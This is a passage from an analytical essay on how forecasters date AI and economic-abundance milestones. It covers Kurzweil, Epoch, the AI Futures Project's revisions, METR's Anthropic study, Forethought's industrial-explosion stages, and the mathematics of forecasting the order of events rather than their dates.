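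Kurzweil uses the threshold method of the previous section, but he argues that the growth rate itself rises. He estimates that computation per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. As with any exponential, changing the threshold has a fairly small effect on the dates. If the brain needed a thousand times more computation than he estimated, the dates would move back by only a decade at one doubling a year.

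The larger difficulty is that the threshold may not mark the right event. Epoch notes that brain-based estimates of the computing power AGI would need vary widely. Even with a correct figure for the brain, the curve would show only when the hardware would be available. Kurzweil's 2029 date also depends on a judgment about how long the software will take.

He has also put dates on progress in general. Diamandis (2025), in *What you missed from the Abundance Summit*, quotes him as predicting that humanity will make "a century's worth of progress" between 2025 and 2035. This is more specific than the phrase "a century in a decade" because it gives the years, but it gives no unit of progress, so nobody could check in 2035 whether it had come true.

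Epoch uses the same basic method over a shorter range, with measured quantities at both ends. It says its dates could be too early if benchmarks don't represent the skills they are supposed to measure, or if developers have tuned their models to the tests. The dates could be too late if, for example, AI automates much of AI research. Epoch's estimate of the practical gain is modest. It thinks AI assistants are likely to raise researchers' productivity by at least 10 to 20 percent on work outside the laboratory, based on trials with programmers who used tools from late 2023.

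### Trends that outlasted wars and recessions

Kurzweil argues that such curves can be trusted because this one continued through two world wars and the Great Depression. He attributes this to the demand for computation, which gives engineers a strong reason to develop the next technology when the current one approaches its limits, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

The main objection is that people remember the trends that lasted. The cruising speed of airliners rose for decades until the jet age, then stopped because faster flight used too much fuel and made too much noise. A forecaster in 1960 could have drawn an equally convincing line through the data. A trend that has survived past shocks may still run into a physical or economic limit.

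Epoch looked for limits on the growth of AI training in investment, data, chips and electricity, and found no compelling reason why any of them would stop it before 2030. It also points out that a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately by extending the trend. This is a good case for extrapolating the computing power that goes into AI over a few years, but it doesn't support a 2035 date for food or fusion. A single successful extrapolation also doesn't establish how often the method works, which would require statistical tests across many technologies.

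### Experts who were too cautious

Supporters of naming dates think specialists underestimate exponential change. Kurzweil argues that people expect the next decade to bring as much change as the last one did, so their expectations fall further short as change accelerates. A recent example comes from mathematics. In July 2025, Litt listed obstacles to autonomous research, including long-term planning and a lack of training data. A year later, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that AI had solved another century-old problem.

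But Litt's statement was more careful than this use of it suggests. He allowed that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear, or might already be gone. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof easily and nobody has to build anything. Robot rental rates so far fit William Blair's later date better than RethinkX's earlier one.

RethinkX would reply that a slow start is normal. Seba and colleagues claim that nearly all users adopt a disruptive technology within 15 years of its launch in their area, which is why established firms notice it too late. That may explain why experts miss a disruption once it is under way, but a forecaster can't use it to identify which new products will be disruptive. Kurzweil and RethinkX have named dates that proved too early, so it isn't safe to ignore cautious experts as a rule either.

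### Dates as tests

Naming a year makes it possible to prove a forecaster wrong. No evidence could refute "Robots will become very cheap" unless the forecast included a price and a date, such as "under $1 an hour before 2035." Wissner-Gross and Diamandis give their moonshots measurable tests for the same reason. RDCO summarizes one of their working principles as automating the evaluation before automating the work.

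Some predictions in the genre are more precise than others, though. *Solving Everything*, an essay in the newsletter Metatrends, predicts that by 2035 every person will have access to personalised swarms of AI agents, which a survey could test. It also predicts that technology will solve humanity's greatest challenges faster than new ones emerge, but a survey couldn't settle this because nobody has a count of solved or new challenges.

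A more serious problem is that a failed prediction can be explained away even when it has a date. If 2035 comes without abundance, Wissner-Gross and Diamandis can say that the world took the Muddle Path. They can answer that they described this path in advance, with its own symptoms, such as AI profits without cheaper public services. That answer would be stronger if they stated beforehand which observations would show that the technology had failed even though institutions had done their part, because otherwise any failure can be blamed on institutions.

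The early dates lessen the problem because a reader can check at the end of 2027 whether formal verification sells for cents and whether software firms have stopped needing human security audits. The schedule predicts both for its first phase. A failure would weaken the chain of predictions that leads to the later dates, though it would not disprove those dates.

### Dates as a call for investment

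Dates can also help people coordinate. A battery maker will hesitate to build for robots that may never be built, and a robot maker will hesitate if it can't count on batteries. A shared date gives both a reason to start. Chipmakers used Moore's law this way. From the 1990s, equipment suppliers learned from industry roadmaps when each new generation of machines had to be ready. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis want governments to back the date with money. In the scheme RDCO describes, a government would put funds in escrow and release them only when someone hits a specified target.

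But a schedule meant to rally investment is partly a plan, and whoever writes it has reason to choose a date that attracts support. Both men also work in the field they promote. Wissner-Gross founded Physical Superintelligence, and Diamandis is executive founder of Singularity University, according to Daily Friend. RethinkX also mixes forecasts with calls to action. Seba and colleagues warn that countries that don't go "all-in" on humanoid robots will seem to stand still beside rivals whose economies could be doubling every year by the late 2030s.

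Wissner-Gross and Diamandis are open about this purpose and call their work a construction schedule. Their best reply is that a forecast that helps bring about its own success is still correct. This holds where investors can speed up the slowest step with more money. If they order more chips, chip output will rise. They have much less control over how long a clinical trial takes or whether a new material has the hoped-for properties, so the enthusiasm created by a predicted date does less to make it come true in medicine or superconductors.

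A missed date can also slow progress. Epoch counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI might fall off its trend. If investors commit money expecting results in 2027, but the results are on course for 2030, they may withdraw before then and delay the results further.

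## The case for giving ranges and revising them

A single year in a forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster was of it. Some forecasters therefore argue that an honest forecast has to give the probability that the milestone will arrive by each year. They also want forecasters to name the conditions the date depends on and revise it in public as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is the clearest example. Its members moved their dates later once and earlier three times between April 2025 and November 2026. Their forecasts concern the automation of AI research, which belongs to the first link in the abundance chain, so a date for cheap robots or cheap energy has to include time for the later links.

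### How *AI 2027* got its year

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from over 100 people. Co-author Scott Alexander summarises the published story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In his summary, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

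A detailed story is an awkward form for a forecast that its authors expect to revise. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says the story's timeline roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028. Lifland explains that shifting the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Its members also still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

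Writing forward can also bias the dates. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter pointed out that someone who keeps choosing the most likely next step will tend to finish too early. Suppose each of two steps has a 40 percent chance of taking one year, a 30 percent chance of taking two and a 30 percent chance of taking three. One year is the most likely length for each step, so a story written this way ends after two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 16 percent, and the most likely total is four years, at 33 percent. One of the scenario's authors replied that by "mode" they had meant the most likely year for the AI milestone. That explains the scenario's title, but the bias could still affect the spacing of events within the story.

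Lifland describes a different kind of error. If a dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks each month's most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 67 percent chance of happening within three years.

### From a story to a distribution

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which calculates dates without a narrative scenario. Its milestones depend on what an AI company would choose. The leading company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. These definitions track economic value more closely than benchmark scores do. But no company will ever face exactly these choices, so outsiders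 could disagree for a long time about whether a milestone has been reached.

The model uses "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm gets the same performance from half the chips, effective compute doubles. To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the forecaster first picks the time horizon an AI must reach to count as one. Kokotajlo initially chose three years of human work at 80 percent success. The forecaster then estimates how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes and adds this up over the doublings needed to reach the chosen horizon.

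Next, the model projects when the leading company will reach that amount. Training compute grows with investment, while software improves through research. Research depends on coding labour, computing power for experiments, and what the group calls research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, so the growth rate g in the arrival-date formula is no longer constant. Once coding is fully automatic, the wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher depends largely on how quickly AI's research taste catches up with the best human's.

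The forecaster gives each uncertain input a range. A computer draws a value from every range, simulates what follows and records the arrival dates. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of dates. Some of the ranges rest on data, but the group admits that others are intuitive guesses. The forecaster can also adjust the result. In December Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he suspected undiscovered mistakes in the model and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

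Time horizons are an imperfect starting point because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

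Even the present uplift is uncertain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but considered these results too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. If Kokotajlo's other two guesses stay the same, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030, a difference of about two and a half years.

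In August the three authors combined the full model with their own judgement and published these forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three took an early arrival seriously, and their 10 percent dates fall within five months of each other. Their 90 percent dates span four decades because they disagree about how likely progress is to stall. Someone who saw only the medians would miss both facts.

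### Nineteen months of revisions

The table gives the medians of the two authors who have forecast from the start.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder, slightly harder than an Automated Coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model, in which AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automatic |
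| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods; progress not far behind the pace of *AI 2027* |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (previously about the end of 2028) | 2027 (previously about 2030) | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

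The rows use different milestones, which hides part of the change in the forecasts. In April 2025 Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. By December he expected AI to take over coding, a lesser milestone, only in late 2029, so his views had shifted by more than the two dates suggest. The group attributed most of the December change to better modelling and a smaller part to new evidence about AI.

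The April 2026 revision combined measurement and judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added METR's results for newer models and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings his date forward by about six months. This is more than a third of his total shift, and it involves no change in the trend.

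In August, Kokotajlo noticed that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the same forecaster had supplied the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results first.

### The November revision

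The largest revision followed mainly from one investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They compared how fast the company's models, including unreleased ones, had improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since that month (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that progress overall had sped up by a factor of about 2, and considered 1.3 and 3 both plausible. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

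From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A rough check gives the same speed-up, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. But at the bottom of METR's range, the same check gives only 1.24, which is close to the 1.2 that the update assumes for May 2026 in one of its model runs and would justify a much smaller revision.

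They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertain inputs. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. They also returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those histories was February 2027, three months after the post appeared. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because the speed-up then had to be growing more slowly than in most of the histories they had kept.

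This agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, and an error in either would move several dates together. The filtered model's answer comes from histories that the forecasters had considered very unlikely three months earlier, so the model may have been wrong about more than the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for its failure without reaching strong conclusions. They also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to change the main result.

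All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The second milestone is closer to cheap cognitive work, but it still doesn't include deployment.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out the limits METR identified in its own evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR also thinks its figure could be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in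 a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Other readers of the report changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam, whose much shorter horizons for OpenAI's agents appeared twelve days after the group's post, argues that the group's forecasts overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He and METR could both be right. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant, and an assistant can speed up a company's work even if it fails at most long tasks on its own. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to succeed at those tasks, so Naam's evidence casts more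 doubt on the 2027 date than on the speed-up.

### When the date depends on policy

For a long time the group had not settled whether its dates took government action into account. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some authors assumed they did not. In August the group decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This change in assumptions may explain some of the difference between its earlier and later dates.

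Anyone using a forecast that assumes no slowdown to predict what will actually happen has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown large enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 30 percent is invented, and nobody could derive it from benchmark trends. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him and that President Trump disagreed.

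Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, but they want one. Their November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments act on it, nobody will find out whether 2027 was right. If they act on only part of it, people could argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial" enough to cancel the forecast. Defining "substantial" in advance would remove this excuse, which resembles the one available to Wissner-Gross and Diamandis through the Muddle Path.

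In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, policy alone delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so the date depends on policy decisions. One reader of the announcement objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the technology by 2028. He also thought the scenario neglected the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies. Extrapolating a trend can't date either of these political developments.

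In this scenario, delaying superintelligence doesn't delay abundance by the same amount. Another reader quoted a footnote in which the group's economic model has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s. The footnote says "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader took to be a slip. Growth of 200-fold in a decade is about 70 percent a year, more than double the rate in the Epoch robot model. A "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the gain, so the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold, even though the governments severely limit AI progress and robot production. These figures are model outputs, and no economy offers a precedent for them.

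### Whether a moving forecast can guide anyone

The authors consider it normal for a forecast to move years later and then years earlier within twelve months, though such a forecast may seem useless to someone deciding whether to retrain or build a factory. Their April 2026 post is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" On this view, a revision means the forecaster has learned something. Kokotajlo describes the procedure as writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking how fast events are following it, and adjusting the remaining dates.

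Probability theory partly supports them. If a forecaster expects that next month she will raise the chance of arrival by 2030 from 40 to 60 percent, she should raise it now. Her future revisions should be unpredictable, and over time some should go each way. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest she reacts too slowly. The group's last three revisions all brought the dates forward, but three in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

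Mowshowitz has better evidence that forecasters reacted slowly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's investigation came out. He thinks many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

Readers can also judge the size of a revision against the forecaster's stated range. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved about two and a half years. His December range ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so anyone who had planned for the whole range had little reason to change course. His November revision is harder to defend, because in August he had given the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, and by November he thought a harder milestone would probably come by the end of 2027. Good forecasters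 should sometimes be this surprised, but if it happens often, their ranges are too narrow.

Public revisions also let readers see which assumption failed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI would need about four more years to do month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his forecast of the rate of progress and identified one of his errors. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. Readers can see that this correction is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

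A range is more useful for some decisions than for others. Mowshowitz advises against any plan that depends on AI not arriving until after 2027, and equally against one that fails if AI takes longer. The August ranges already supported that advice, since all three authors gave at least a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and at least a 10 percent chance that it would come after April 2030. The November revision made early preparation more urgent, but a sensible plan still had to cover a late arrival. A battery maker who must choose the size of a factory years ahead has a harder problem, because each change in the median changes the best size. She can limit her losses by building in stages, which costs somewhat more per battery but lets her stop.

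## The case for trusting the order more than the dates

A battery maker who builds her factory in stages can manage without knowing what year robots will become cheap, as long as she knows what will happen before then. Some forecasters think they can predict the order of events more reliably than the dates. They expect AI to transform thinking first, physical work later and the price of most goods last, whether the process takes ten years or fifty.

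### Three stages of physical growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, gives the fullest argument for such an order. They define an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start after a similar loop in which AI improves AI, and to go through three stages.

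In the first stage people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow what she does and advise her in real time. AI could also use the data from all the workers to reorganise the factory. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple output. Office workers whose jobs AI has taken over might double the manual workforce by joining it. The product is 12, which Forethought gives as "about 10X".

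The estimate is generous. The best firms may be more productive partly because they employ the best workers, in which case the first two factors count the same advantage twice. The world also has far fewer office workers than manual workers, so moving them all into manual work wouldn't double the manual workforce. But a smaller gain wouldn't change the stage's place in the order, which depends only on its needing better AI but not better robots.

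In the second stage, machines replace manual workers, including in the factories that make the machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought tentatively estimates that with cheap and abundant AI to control them, robots would at first double in about a year, even with today's physical technology. One of its two calculations is based on how quickly industry could reproduce its own capital. In 2022 American manufacturing produced value equal to about half of its physical capital, so it could in principle copy itself in about two years, and AI management might cut that by a factor of two to four. The other calculation works out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year,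 so it would earn back a price of $100,000 in five months. The need for new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

Both results are rough, and the appendix that contains them ends with "a few years" instead. In a later series, which Forethought presents on its podcast, the physicist Damon Binder also finds roughly annual doubling if labour were free. His result is not fully independent, because he was one of two people who suggested the factory calculation to Davidson and Hadshar.

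The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble larger structures. Small things can reproduce faster than big ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks it is reasonable to guess that such machines could eventually double in number in days or weeks. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill rename the last two stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing" but keep them in the same order.

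### Why physical growth should start later and run slower

Forethought gives three reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. Cognitive tasks are less varied than physical ones, at least in fields such as AI research. People leave records of cognitive work in documents and meeting notes, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. And purely virtual tasks don't involve friction, breakage or awkward objects.

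Physical growth should also be slower once it starts. AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Together these give 1.5 doublings a year, or one every eight months. Forethought guesses one doubling every one to four years for robot technology. Software is also much easier to copy than robots. As soon as a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them.

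Denain and Rivière (2026) quantify that wait in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. Makers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The report's scenario assumes that at the end of 2027 such robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them becomes almost unlimited. Much of 2028 would go into building factories, which takes six to nine months in China when builders hurry and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build robots, so the wait could be shorter. It could hardly disappear, because the factories would still have to be built.

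The length of the second stage shows how much looser the dates are than the order. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Let the first doubling take d years, and let the growth rate double after every n doublings. The stage then lasts

nd + nd/2 + nd/4 + …,

which never exceeds 2nd years. If d is 1 and n is 1, it is over in less than two years. If d is 3, in line with the "few years" of the appendix, and n is 5, it could take nearly thirty. Forethought's own ranges therefore allow the third stage to begin in one decade or in another, but in both cases it comes third.

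### A clock that starts with powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei counts years from the arrival of "powerful AI" instead of naming a calendar year. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can be run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he sets that question aside. He predicts that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in the five to ten years after it arrives. That period would end between 2032 and 2037 if powerful AI arrived in 2027, and between 2040 and 2045 if it arrived in 2035, so a delay in its arrival wouldn't make the prediction wrong.

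This is an interval claim, so it is riskier than a claim about order alone. Amodei bases it on how long laboratory work takes. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, researchers have to repeat some experiments, and some discoveries depend on tools that come from earlier ones. He is open to the idea of AI delivering a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could deliver a hundred years in one. He is therefore surer of the minimum delay than of how much AI will achieve in that time.

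He is also less confident that AI can bring about economic growth and reduce inequality than that it can invent technologies, because human constraints matter more in an economy. If he is right, a family could have access to new cures well before its rent and groceries became cheap.

The relative clock's starting point is ambiguous because Amodei's definition combines several abilities that may not arrive together. A system might prove theorems better than any mathematician years before it could be trusted to run a laboratory for two weeks. Two observers could therefore start the clock at different times and disagree about whether the ten years had passed, even if they agreed about every event.

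### Errors that move every date together

Both arguments depend on a forecaster's errors being largely shared, meaning that they move several arrival dates in the same direction. The simplest shared error is a wrong overall pace. Let the pace multiplier k be the actual speed of progress divided by the speed assumed in the scenario. An event due in t years then arrives in t/k years.

If k is 0.65, an event that the scenario puts two years away arrives after 3.1 years, and one it puts ten years away arrives after 15.4. The second date is wrong by more than five years, and the interval between the events grows from 8 years to 12.3. But dividing both times by the same positive k can't change which is smaller, so the order is still right. The same multiplier would stretch Amodei's five to ten years to about eight to fifteen, if it applied to laboratory work as well as to AI.

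A shared error can also shift every date by the same number of years instead of scaling them in proportion, as when a late start delays every milestone but leaves the intervals between them unchanged. Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, expects something between a uniform shift and proportional scaling. He thinks shorter timelines go with faster progress afterwards, so if AI takes over AI research sooner than he expects, the next milestones should also follow more quickly.

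None of this supports trusting the order of milestones that have different causes. A shortage of AI chips would delay the automation of research and everything that depends on it, but would have little effect on the price of solar panels, which has been falling for decades without help from AI.

### Steps that need an earlier step

The predicted order of two events is most reliable when the second cannot happen without the first, because the order then holds whatever the dates turn out to be. A factory that runs with no people in it, for example, needs software that can direct its machines, so that software has to come first or at the same time.

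Many of the links in abundance timelines are weaker than this, because the earlier step only helps the later one. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an example in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She compares AI research with AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on, and defines three milestones for each. At adequacy, AI could keep the work going without people, at some pace above zero. At parity, losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left.

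Cotra expects research to reach these milestones first and production to follow. She thinks AI that had fully taken over AI research would produce successors that learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and make chips. This is a good reason to expect research to lead. But companies are already teaching robots by other means, so slow progress in automated research wouldn't stop robotics.

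Amodei thinks some discoveries in biology have to wait for earlier ones, but many, perhaps most, are independent, so AI could work on hundreds of them at once. Because these discoveries don't depend on each other, nobody can say in which order they will arrive.

### The probability that one milestone comes first

When neither event needs the other, the forecaster can still calculate how likely the predicted order is. Suppose her forecasts for the arrival times of A and B each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with standard deviations σA and σB. Let the gap be the number of years between the two central dates, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in the two dates, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

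A comes before B whenever B's arrival time minus A's is positive. On average that difference equals the gap, and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB. So

P(A before B) = Φ( gap / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in the brackets. The last term under the root is the important one. The larger the shared part of the error, the more of it cancels when one date is subtracted from the other.

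The table gives the result when both standard deviations are five years.

| Gap between central dates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 5 years | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 10 years | 0.92 | 0.98 | more than 0.99 |

In the middle row, where the gap is five years, unrelated errors give a 76 percent chance of the right order. That is better than chance but too unreliable for a decision such as building a factory. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance rises to 99 percent, even though each date is as uncertain as before and has only a 16 percent chance of falling within a year of the forecast. This is the strongest mathematical support for trusting the order more than the dates.

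It depends heavily on ρ, though, and nobody has measured ρ for these milestones. One way to judge a value of ρ is to split the error in each date into a part that both milestones share and a part specific to that milestone. If ρ is 0.9 and each error has a standard deviation of five years, the specific part has a standard deviation of only 1.6 years. A forecaster who chose that value would be claiming that, if she knew exactly how fast AI in general would progress, she could date each milestone to within about a year and a half two times out of three. That might be reasonable for two software milestones, but it is hard to believe for humanoid robots, because problems with their hands or joints alone could delay them by a decade.

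The gap between the median dates for two milestones can also overstate the typical wait between them. Greenblatt points out that the gap is larger than the median wait when the distributions have long tails on the late side, because each step has some chance of taking very long and those chances add up. His medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top human experts at remote work are 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035. The wait between parity in AI research and parity in AI production may likewise be shorter than the medians suggest. Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a version of production that also covers winning wars, a gap of more than three and a half years. Cotra's are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production, a gap of a little over two years.

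So the normal formula is only an approximation, and its symmetrical curves can also cause errors in the other direction. If the only error is a shared one in pace, the order can never change. The formula still gives a small chance that it will, because a normal distribution allows negative arrival times, which would put the events in the past in reverse order.

### How an order fails

The bottom two links of the chain, cheap robots and cheap energy, are the most likely to arrive at nearly the same time. In the earlier worked example, solar power with storage reached its target only about ten months after robots did. According to the first row of the table, a gap that small gives the predicted order a 55 to 65 percent chance of being right. Solar power would come first if robot output doubled every thirteen and a half months instead of every twelve. It would also come first if AI were a year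 late, because the robots in the example depend on the AI and the solar panels don't.

Automated research and automated office work, at the top of the chain, may also arrive at nearly the same time. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* opposes the popular view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research, and cites Amodei's essay as an example of that view. Besides reasoning, a researcher has to plan, use equipment, and keep track of a project for months. A system that could do all of that could probably do most other jobs as well. If so, a scenario that puts years between automated research and automated office work would be wrong even if AI progressed as fast as its author expected.

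Independent trends can also cross. According to Denain and Rivière, makers produced 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, five times as many as humanoids, but humanoid output was doubling every six months and four-legged output every ten. At those rates, humanoids would reach ten million a year in 4.6 years and four-legged robots in 5.8. But they consider the current humanoid rate an anomaly, partly because output started from such a small base. In one scenario, they assume that the humanoid doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027. If it had been nine months from the start, humanoids would take 7.0 years, and four-legged robots would reach ten million first. Two forecasters with the same data and slightly different estimates of one growth rate could therefore predict opposite orders.

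A substitute can remove a stage. Forethought notes that robots could double even faster if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology before any industrial explosion. The third stage would then begin without the second. The first stage could also be skipped. Workers may refuse to wear cameras and take orders from software, and if capable robots are already on sale when the dispute ends, employers will have little reason to keep pursuing that arrangement.

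Policy can delay one step without delaying the others. Amodei names nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as technologies that work well but have had less effect because of regulation or misplaced fear. He observes that people usually adopt technologies they can choose for themselves, such as medicines and phones, while the technologies that societies hold back, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective decisions. Power plants and transmission lines depend on such decisions, so energy is the step whose timing politics is most likely to change.

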